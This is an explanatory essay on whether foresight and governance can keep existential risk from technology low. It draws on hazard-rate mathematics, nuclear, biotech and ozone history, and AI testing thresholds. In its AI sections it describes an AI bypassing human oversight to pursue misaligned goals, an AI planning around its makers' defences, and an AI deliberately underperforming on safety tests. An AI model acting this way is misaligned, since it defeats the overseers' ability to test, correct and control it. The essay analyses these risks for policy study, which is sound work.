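# Can awareness and governance control existential risk from technology?

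## The claim and what it requires

An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. When Fitch interviewed the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord about his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave two examples in which people survive: a collapse that leaves the survivors as foragers forever, and a totalitarian world regime that nobody can ever escape. Until the twentieth century, the main existential risks came from nature. Since the atomic bomb, people have been able to create them, and there is a growing literature on whether societies that build dangerous technologies can also control them.

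The optimistic answer is that societies can control existential risk from technology if they keep the dangers in mind and practise parallel governance, which means building rules, institutions and safeguards while they are still developing a technology, not after it has done harm. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter for the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, argues that horizon scanning, policy research and adaptable institutions could keep catastrophic risks acceptably low while preserving the gains from technology. Ord told Fitch that a more mature humanity would spend as much time and talent on governing new technologies as it now spends on developing them.

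The strongest version of the claim starts from the premise that the danger is real. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, expects that present institutions will discover cheap and simple means of mass destruction. He still thinks that good futures come from people who accept such risks and work to overcome them, and he proposes "coceleration", the speeding up of safety together with capability. The historical record gives this view some support. Over about 150 years, life expectancy in the United Kingdom doubled from 40 to 80 and average real income rose more than sevenfold. Beckstead and Ord point out that those figures already reflect the harm from every industrial accident and side effect in that period. The claim also has support from the fact that human-made dangers, unlike supervolcanoes, depend on human decisions.

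However, the record covers only dangers small enough for humanity to survive. Ord himself cautions that there have been too few generations of technological progress for us to know what a once-a-century event looks like.

### Two dangers, and why nature worries researchers less

Two cases dominate the discussion. One is an AI system that escapes its makers' control. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes, describes the usual scenario. Developers build a system that acts on its own and plans better than any person, but its goals differ from theirs in some respect. The system bypasses human oversight because it is an obstacle to those goals, and people die out because nothing in the goals requires their survival. Many research leaders consider this highly unlikely, but in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited in the review, 37.8% to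 51.4%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparably bad outcome from advanced AI.

The other case is a pathogen that someone engineers and releases on purpose. Natural selection limits how destructive a disease can become, because a strain that is lethal and contagious enough would kill off its hosts. Beckstead and Ord worry that bioengineering could overcome this limit.

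Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, with one in ten for AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. These are personal judgements, and he claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the pandemic figure as too high.

Humanity's long survival suggests that natural extinction risks are small compared with these numbers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that survival to estimate how high the natural extinction rate could plausibly be. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, *Homo sapiens* would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving its 200,000 years so far. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the two million years since the genus *Homo*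 appeared gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 a year.

The three researchers modelled the bias that might arise because only survivors can examine fossils. In their simplest model, it moved the bounds by less than a factor of two, because survivors of a high extinction rate would typically have a short past, and ours is long. Seth Baum, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, cautions that the estimate leaves out how old hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization.

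The past offers less reassurance about human-made risks. Applied to the roughly 80 years since the first atomic bombs, the same calculation excludes only rates above about 3% a year by the one-in-ten standard. It therefore cannot rule out a large danger, though it does not show that one exists. The near misses do suggest a higher figure. President Kennedy later said that during the Cuban missile crisis the odds of nuclear war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even".

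### What "controllable" can mean

People who call these risks controllable may mean quite different things. Often they mean that for each known danger, someone can name a measure that would make it less likely. Hardly anyone disputes this, but reducing each known danger doesn't necessarily reduce the total risk. If a society halves every danger on its list while the list doubles in length, it is no safer than before.

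A stronger reading is that continual effort can keep the yearly risk low. The mathematician John von Neumann took a similar position in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes at length. He expected no cure for the dangers of progress, and thought that safety was relative and came from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

The most demanding meaning is that the total risk over all future time stays finite. To see how far this goes beyond a low yearly risk, some definitions are necessary. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. If δ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, then

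cumulative risk up to time T: X(T) = ∫₀ᵀ δ(t) dt

chance of surviving to time T: S(T) = e^(−X(T))

In the economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use these definitions to show that humanity has a nonzero chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if cumulative risk is finite. Roughly speaking, this requires the world to keep getting safer.

Suppose the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year. After 1,000 years the cumulative risk is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so the chance of survival is e⁻¹, or about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the hazard rate instead starts at 0.1% but falls smoothly, halving every century, the cumulative risk over all time is 0.1 / ln 2, or about 0.144, and the chance of surviving forever is about 87%. On a third path, between these two, the hazard rate falls to half its starting level after one century, a third after two, a quarter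 after three, and so on.

| Hazard rate, starting at 0.1% a year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years | All time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 37% | nearly 0 | 0 |
| A half, a third, a quarter... | 93% | 79% | 40% | 0 |
| Halves every century | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

On the path in the middle row, the danger falls every year forever, but catastrophe is still certain in the long run because the yearly risks fall too slowly for their sum to converge. The chance of surviving the first century is 93% on both this path and the safe one, so nobody could tell them apart by that figure.

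If institutions perform equally well every year and the dangers do not change, the top row describes the result. This counts as control if control means keeping the yearly risk low, but not if it means keeping the total finite. A finite total requires either safeguards that keep improving fast enough or some lasting change after which the danger fades.

Even a more modest standard than safety over all time requires very low risk. Safety over all time may seem unreasonable to ask for, since nature will presumably end humanity at some point anyway. Ord mentions a million years as the time humanity would have left if it lasted as long as a typical species. For an even chance of surviving that long, the average yearly risk must stay below about 1 in 1.4 million. A risk of 0.1% a year is about 1,400 times too high, although it is only about half the yearly risk implied by Ord's estimate of one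 in six per century.

Anyone who thinks that the present hazard rate is high and still hopes for a long future must therefore believe that we live in a temporary period of danger, which writers on the subject call a "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge Thorstad's complaint that supporters have mostly asserted this hypothesis without a strong defence, and they defend it with a growth model in which richer societies buy more safety.

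### Danger from staying and danger from moving

The shape of the hazard curve depends on where the danger comes from. State risk accrues for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk, which some authors call step risk, comes from each advance to a new level. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and gives asteroids as an example of state risk. Unless somebody deflects it, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest transition risk.

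State risk accumulates over time. Freezing technology at a level where the hazard rate is above zero would put the world on the constant path, where the chance of survival falls toward zero. Transition risk can depend much less on how much time passes. Ten advances that each carry a 2% chance of catastrophe leave an 82% chance of survival, whether they take a century or a millennium. Delay helps if people use the time to make the next advance safer, or if they decide never to make that advance.

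The EA Forum entry associates human-made risks in general with transitions, but engineered pathogens fit that description poorly. Once the knowledge and equipment are widespread, each year brings another chance that someone will use them. The two main cases may therefore call for different policies on the speed of technological development.

### The steps

Several conditions must hold for the total risk to stay finite, or even for the yearly risk to stay low. Most of them come from Beckstead and Ord's reasons why existential risks are hard to manage.

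1. Somebody foresees the danger. Ordinary regulation learns from accidents, but after an existential catastrophe nobody is left to learn.
2. Governments and companies act on the warning. The measures will be speculative, which makes agreement on them hard to reach.
3. Somebody pays for safety. Protection from extinction is a global public good, and markets usually supply too little of those. The costs of regulation fall on particular industries and regulators, while many of the people who benefit are not yet born.
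4. There is enough time. A technology may develop faster than political institutions can respond.
5. Agreements or other constraints bind rivals. For some threats, a single country that does not comply could undo the efforts of the rest.
6. Societies stop small groups. Engineering a virus takes modest knowledge and equipment compared with building a nuclear weapon, so the number of people to watch may become very large. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis takes this worry furthest, holding that some level of technology will very probably devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

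These steps interact, because waiting for a clearer warning can use up time needed to act on it, as recent AI policy illustrates. Dario Amodei has a stake in that policy as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company could see that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the risks would take. It feared that early laws would impose pointless duties and miss the real hazards, so it backed disclosure rules first. He connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei now considers the risks plain enough for binding rules. He proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological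 weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. He also worries that the first official actions are at least a year behind the technology.

If all six steps had to succeed, and each had a 90% chance independent of the others, the whole chain would succeed only 53% of the time. But people can sometimes make up for a failure at one step at another. Slower development can compensate for a late warning. If a small group evades the police and releases a pathogen, vaccines and quarantine may still contain it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues with three layers of defence: prevention, response to a catastrophe that has begun, and resilience among the survivors. If each layer failed one time in ten, independently of the others, only one threat in a thousand would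 get through all three. The COVID-19 pandemic showed something similar on a smaller scale. It exposed weaknesses in global institutions and preparedness but also spurred innovation in vaccines, according to *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024).

That calculation assumes the layers fail independently, which is doubtful. A slow legislature can delay the response to a warning, funding for safety and a treaty with a rival all at once. The layers also protect against some risks better than others. A virus does not plan around a quarantine, but an AI system that plans better than its makers might well plan around their defences. Response and resilience would then offer little protection, and safety would depend almost entirely on prevention.

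## Whether dangers can be foreseen in time

If safety from advanced AI depends mostly on prevention, someone has to recognise the danger in time to prevent it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave what is still the standard reason to doubt that anyone can.

### Collingridge's dilemma

While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course because few people depend on it. But nobody knows what harm it will do, since that depends on how firms build it and how people use it. The government therefore cannot justify controls and would not know which ones to choose. By the time the harm is plain, firms have invested in the technology, other products rely on it, and many people would lose from any change. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge's summary that by then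 control "has become costly and slow". For example, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust only in the 1950s, when the city already depended on cars.

Collingridge, who did not expect better prediction to solve the problem, advised societies to prefer decisions they could correct later. He measured how correctable a decision is by its "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. Many small power stations, for example, have a lower control cost than a few huge ones that take a decade to build and need their own infrastructure. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and, where nobody knows the control cost in advance, choosing the option with low fixed costs, though he accepted that this flexibility would sacrifice some economies of scale.

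A plan to correct mistakes after they happen assumes that someone will survive to notice them and pay for the correction. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) uses insurance to show why this assumption fails for extinction, since even the richest insurer could not pay out afterwards.

Collingridge thought that societies should avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps, so a society that followed him would not build a technology that might destroy it the first time it failed. However, it would have to know beforehand which technologies are that dangerous, and according to his own dilemma, this knowledge tends to arrive late. Discoveries raise a further difficulty. Bostrom observes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that "we cannot un-invent", so even if a government can close every reactor, it cannot undo the discovery that made them possible.

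*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with several decades of later experience and finds it real but often manageable. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. For example, an engineer who has never seen a new type of furnace can still work out what it will emit. Rare accidents in nuclear power and civil aviation are hard to predict, but a small number of competent operators can build in many layers of protection, and they learn from minor failures.

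The hardest cases in the article are those where the mechanism of harm is unknown until scientists discover it. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were already in wide use when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer. Regulators eventually responded, but the article counts such late corrections as successes only where natural systems can tolerate the delay. It also places AI among the loosely defined technologies that are hard to understand and control because their risks depend so much on how people use them.

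Its conclusion about extreme risks is more cautious. In recent decades scientists have examined whether recombinant DNA, modified flu viruses and new particle colliders could cause a catastrophe. The DNA and collider research went ahead without one. This could mean that the risks were assessed carefully, or that the assessments were a formality and the outcome was good luck.

### Two calculations about bombs

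During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, considered an unprecedented danger. The explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy released might keep the reaction going until the whole atmosphere burned. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk.

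The physicists could settle the question by comparing two rates, because the fire can spread only if fusion adds energy to the hot air faster than electrons radiate it away. Three project scientists summarised the calculations in a 1946 report, and Inside Science quotes their conclusion that the energy losses always outweigh the gains.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three scientists assumed that every collision produced a reaction. They chose the more dangerous assumption whenever they were unsure. Even so, the safety margin became thin only at temperatures far higher than any bomb then under consideration could reach. They judged it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they still recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

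The odds people often quote for this episode are less reliable. They come from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Nautilus reports that Compton would proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. A press report quoted in *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) puts the figure at slightly less than one in three million, nine times smaller. The 1946 report compares energies and gives no such probability. But whatever number Compton had in mind, the physicists identified a possible existential danger from theory alone and had good reason to dismiss it before the first test.

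Less than nine years after that test, American weapon designers seriously underestimated a much more ordinary quantity, the yield of a bomb. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, they expected about 6 megatons, with a possible range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* describes fallout over 7,000 square miles, which irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

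The usual explanation for the miscalculation is the bomb's fuel, in which about 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers failed to see how much this fuel would add to the yield. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an analysis of arguments about the safety of particle colliders, specifies that their model left out the reactions of lithium-7.

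That explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern Los Alamos computer codes show only a minor contribution from lithium-7. At their request, colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory checked this with Livermore's own codes and got similar results. Scientists in 1954 did know little about lithium-7, and their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the original calculations, perhaps in how the calculations described materials under extreme conditions, and think the true cause may never be fully understood.

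Experts can misunderstand an accident for decades, which makes it harder to learn from. In one famous case, both the laboratory's own documents and popular histories repeated a plausible account that blamed the model's treatment of lithium-7. Correcting that treatment would have improved the model but would not have removed the main error.

Bravo also bears on how much trust to put in a calculation that shows a tiny risk. *The Black Hole Case* takes the example from Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, and asks whether the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider could be as flawed as the work at Los Alamos. The total risk has two parts:

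P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(catastrophe | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of catastrophe at one in three million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, about thirty times the calculated risk. These numbers are invented, but in general, when the stated risk is very small, most of the real risk comes from the possibility that the argument behind it is wrong.

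The atmospheric calculation stands up to this test better than the Bravo prediction would have. It was meant to find an upper limit and used cautious assumptions at each uncertain point, so a moderate mistake probably wouldn't have changed its conclusion. The Bravo designers wanted a best estimate, and the range they gave with it was too narrow.

### Wrong estimates and missing ideas

Bravo's designers knew the explosion would be very large but misjudged its size. A wider safety zone would have helped, and an independent check might have. Neither helps against a danger that nobody has thought of, because there is no estimate to check or add a margin to.

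Some experts failed to foresee the atomic bomb. In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the nucleus, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". According to Bostrom, Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first bomb exploded less than twelve years later. Even near the end of the project, Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer, insisted that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen points out that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well. But he did not know some recent physics, without which the bomb seemed absurd.

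Foresight works best where people already understand the process that would do the damage. Physicists could ask whether the atmosphere would burn because the theory behind the bomb also applied to the air around it. Rutherford had no such theory of chain reactions in 1933, and the makers of chlorofluorocarbons were not thinking about chemistry in the stratosphere. Engineered pandemics partly meet this condition, since biologists know a good deal about how diseases spread. Biologists have also warned against mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, before anyone can make it.

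### Foresight about AI

For years, researchers have discussed the danger of losing control over AI, but they lack a theory that would let them calculate its likelihood. The press report mentioned above says that the physicist Max Tegmark and three students tried to fill this gap by proposing a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

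This figure deserves much less confidence than the calculation he named the constant after. The wartime physicists could calculate an upper limit on the fusion rate by assuming that every collision produced a reaction. Nobody has a comparable limit on what an AI system more capable than its makers could do, or an agreed way to measure how reliably people could contain it. An estimate of the probability of escape therefore depends heavily on judgement, and other experts who judge differently could reach a much lower figure.

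Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed account of how the catastrophe would happen. Nielsen gives three reasons why this is hard to provide. First, if a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence, so the account leaves out what is distinctive about the threat. Second, a convincing argument would probably lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. Third, anyone who can describe a workable route to extinction has good reason not to publish it. These reasons explain why the evidence might be thin even if the danger were real. They do not show that it is real, because someone worried about an imaginary danger could give the same reasons.

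Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check because they can be compared with later benchmark results. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) about future progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

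This is evidence about the speed of progress. A benchmark measures success at set tasks, and experts could underestimate future test scores while overestimating the risk of extinction. Still, underestimating speed is a problem for governance, because officials who expect a capability in six years lose half their planned preparation time if it arrives in three.

### What a threshold has to measure

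Defenders of parallel governance can reply that nobody needs an exact forecast. A river town does not know when the next flood will come, but it can install a gauge and decide at what water level people must leave. Similarly, a government could decide now which test results would oblige an AI company to add safeguards or stop, and companies have written such thresholds into their own safety policies. Scientists have also acted without a measured warning. Sundaram recounts that when molecular biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, they acknowledged that "no hazard has yet been established".

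The reply is good, but it requires measurement instead of a forecast. A threshold works only if several conditions are met.

A measure of risk must track the danger. Computing power, which Amodei would use to decide which models need testing, is relatively easy to measure. But better methods can make a model more dangerous without more computing power, so the amount used works better as a trigger for closer examination than as a measure of risk. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but they are harder to build.

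There must also be enough time between the alarm and the harm. One widely used measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose, for illustration, that serious danger begins at a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that a regulator sets the threshold at 16 hours. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, then

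warning time = doubling time × log₂(160 / 16) ≈ 3.3 × doubling time

If the model's horizon doubles every seven months, the regulator has about 23 months to respond, but only about 13 if it doubles every four months. If the test understates the horizon by half, the alarm comes one doubling time late. The wait between tests further reduces the time left to respond. A regulator who does not know where the danger begins cannot calculate the warning time, so some forecasting is still necessary.

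Finally, the instrument has to work at the level that matters, and at present it does so poorly. METR, the research organisation that developed the time horizon measure, stated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it could report only a horizon of at least 16 hours. In the example above, a regulator could just about tell that the alarm had gone off, but not whether the next model stood at 20 hours or at 150.

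METR can write longer tasks, so this ceiling may be temporary. But a task that takes a skilled person a month is expensive to create and to try out on people, and models may improve faster than the tests. In the meantime, it is sensible to set thresholds well inside the range that existing tests can measure, even though warnings will come early and some harmless models will be restricted.

A capable AI system might recognise a safety test and perform below its ability, which would make test results least reliable for the systems that matter most. A low score is good evidence of safety only if the testers have made a serious effort to draw out everything the system can do.

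Some dangers may give no gradual signal to measure. The time horizons of AI models have risen from one model to the next, but a discovery that makes mass killing easy could come in a single step, as the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to Szilard. Bostrom argues that in some such cases the protective system would have to be in place before the invention. A threshold could then help only if it applied to something earlier, such as the kind of experiment a laboratory proposes to run.

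## Whether warnings have led to restraint

Foresight and good tests protect people only if someone acts on them. In three well-known twentieth-century episodes, scientists warned of dangers that nobody had yet observed, and the responses were very different.

### Nuclear weapons

Szilard saw earlier than almost anyone what a chain reaction could lead to, and his first response was secrecy. He patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it out of print. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin. Szilard then asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish their measurements of the neutrons that fission releases, since these would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem in New York, reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group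 in Paris refused and published in the spring of 1939. Within days of its April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives.

One group had been enough to defeat the plan. American physicists did begin to withhold papers in 1940, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer published anything on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and urged Stalin to start a bomb programme.

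In the summer of 1939, Leo Szilard drafted most of a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. Einstein warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He asked for closer contact between the government and the physicists, and for faster experiments. Roosevelt set up a small committee, and the Manhattan Project followed in 1942.

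A government listened to the warning, but it responded by building a bomb rather than with restraint. The scientists feared the weapon less than they feared that Hitler would have it first. In late 1944, Allied intelligence found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, and almost nobody followed him. In July 1945, about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan before offering it public terms of surrender, but the petition had no effect.

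After the war many people thought that only a new political order could contain the danger. Sundaram recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a single world government with a monopoly on military force. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a more modest plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and settle inspection later. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

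The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, and by then five countries had the bomb. The treaty let those five keep it in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and gained access to civil nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A tenth, South Africa, built six bombs and later dismantled them.

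Nine nuclear-armed states is far better than 25, but it is hard to say how much of the difference the Non-Proliferation Treaty explains. Many countries relied on American protection, and some never wanted nuclear weapons. The weapons are also hard to build in secret, because highly enriched uranium and plutonium require large plants that inspectors have a fair chance of finding. (Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines a world without this obstacle.) The treaty also did little about the arsenals that already existed. The world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s before falling to about 12,000, and the decline may not last. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals.

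### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from different sources, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy such molecules. Biologists who heard about the work at a conference in 1973 worried that altered bacteria might harm people. Sundaram describes two letters that followed. The first was a request for the American academies to study the hazard. In the second, published in 1974, Berg and his colleagues called on scientists to voluntarily postpone certain experiments until an international conference could discuss them. As far as anyone can tell, scientists complied.

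The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. In three days the participants agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and to develop safer host organisms. They also agreed to keep deferring the most worrying work, including experiments with DNA from pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued rules on this basis for the laboratories it supported. The rules came about three years after the first alarm, and no accident had forced the participants or the agency to act.

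Berg acknowledged at the time that the pause would delay some worthwhile research and might end some of it. But most of the work stopped for less than a year. The field was small, its members knew one another, and they depended heavily on public grants. No company was yet selling a product made with the technique.

Sundaram also reports criticism of the meeting. About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, so the scientists may have been trying to prevent stricter regulation from outside. Biological warfare and gene therapy were not on the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner objected that the participants had reduced the issue to a technical problem that needed "a technical fix".

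The Asilomar agenda left out warfare, which limits what can be learned from the conference about engineered pandemics. The participants wanted to prevent accidents in their own laboratories and had good reason to follow rules that protected them and their staff. They could not impose those rules on people who meant to do harm, such as those in the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons programme.

### The ozone layer

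Molina and Rowland published their warning about chlorofluorocarbons in 1974. Manufacturers disputed it, but in 1978 the United States banned the gases from most spray cans. The ban was easy because other propellants were available, and some were cheaper. There was no ready alternative for refrigeration, foams and solvents. These uses kept growing, and world production of the gases was soon rising again.

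In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Models had not predicted this loss. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. The Protocol restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did.

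Substitutes made the agreement affordable, but companies developed them partly because they expected regulation. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back its search around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A government that waits for cheap substitutes before regulating may therefore wait a long time.

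It is hard to say whether the warning or the damage produced the Montreal Protocol. Negotiations began before anyone had reported the ozone hole, and diplomats signed the Protocol before scientists had proved that chlorofluorocarbons caused the hole. But the Protocol came thirteen years after the warning, and countries made firm commitments only after the hole had alarmed the public. The delay was tolerable because the ozone layer thinned gradually and can recover, probably by the middle of this century over most of the world.

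### The price of holding back

| | Warning | First restraint | Binding rules | Main cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1939 | 1940, secrecy among physicists | 1970 | A rival might get the bomb first |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1974, voluntary pause | 1976, for American grant holders | Some experiments start later |
| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1978, American ban on most sprays | 1989, when the Protocol took effect | Industry must develop substitutes |

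In these cases, how much each party stood to lose by holding back explains the speed of the response better than the strength of the evidence does. The biologists had the weakest evidence of danger and acted within about a year. Hiroshima left no doubt about what nuclear weapons do, yet a treaty against their spread took another 25 years. A biologist who paused lost a few months, and colleagues elsewhere were pausing too, but a government that gave up the bomb alone risked defeat by a rival that kept it.

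Three cases cannot establish a rule, especially since successes like Asilomar and Montreal get more attention than less successful warnings. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the United Nations' debate on autonomous weapons to 2013, when a special rapporteur warned that such weapons might target civilians. Thirteen years later, there is still no binding treaty, although the ozone negotiators reached theirs in the same amount of time, and Goldberg describes a recent setback in the talks on autonomous weapons. Here too, restraint would mean giving up a possible military advantage.

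### The argument from precedent

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Both had earlier signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours to prohibit everywhere. The campaign cites the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents.

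Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that rival states can cooperate on dangerous technology when they see that it serves their own interest. It points out that states with fundamentally different world views have worked together on the ozone layer, disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. It also mentions two agreements from the past two years, on cybercrime and ocean conservation, which states reached when relations between them were already poor.

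However, the precedents differ in how much governments had to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and neither had to sacrifice anything it valued. States that renounced human cloning lost little. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for AI, because both technologies offer power as well as danger. The treaty slowed the spread of the bomb but came too late to prevent an arms race. If the first few nuclear weapons had been able to destroy humanity by themselves, limiting their spread after 1970 would not have helped.

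The precedents also support different views of who should make the rules. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists restrained their own research. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Robinson then chaired, reject self-regulation by the AI industry because they consider the possible consequences too catastrophic. The economic facts support them, since the biologists had grants to protect, whereas AI companies have investors and competitors.

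### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) draw a less hopeful conclusion from the same history in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House. They argue that global rules on AI have failed for political reasons, not for lack of foresight, because the leading countries see too much advantage in the technology. In their view, binding rules may become feasible only once a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

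Experts had long understood the risks of nuclear accidents and of weakly regulated banks, but governments acted after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08. The financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and to stricter international rules on bank capital. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former chief of staff of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives another example, the International Energy Agency, which governments created soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

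Wilkinson and colleagues concede that crises have not reliably produced good rules, and cite the response to COVID-19 as an example. They find that governments do best in a crisis when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist, so they recommend drafting treaties and red lines in advance and giving public AI safety institutes formal powers to use in an emergency. The ozone negotiations went roughly this way. The Vienna Convention set no limits itself, but it gave diplomats a framework to which they could add limits after the ozone hole was reported.

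The two camps agree on much of the practical work for the coming years, but they differ on whether governments will accept binding limits before something goes badly wrong. This difference is crucial for existential risks, because people can learn from a crisis only if they survive it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, another supporter of the red lines, makes this point about AI, warning that "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes".

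A simple model gives a sense of what waiting costs. Suppose that survivable crises occur at an average rate *a* and unsurvivable ones at a rate *b*, independently of each other. Then

chance that the first crisis is survivable = a / (a + b)

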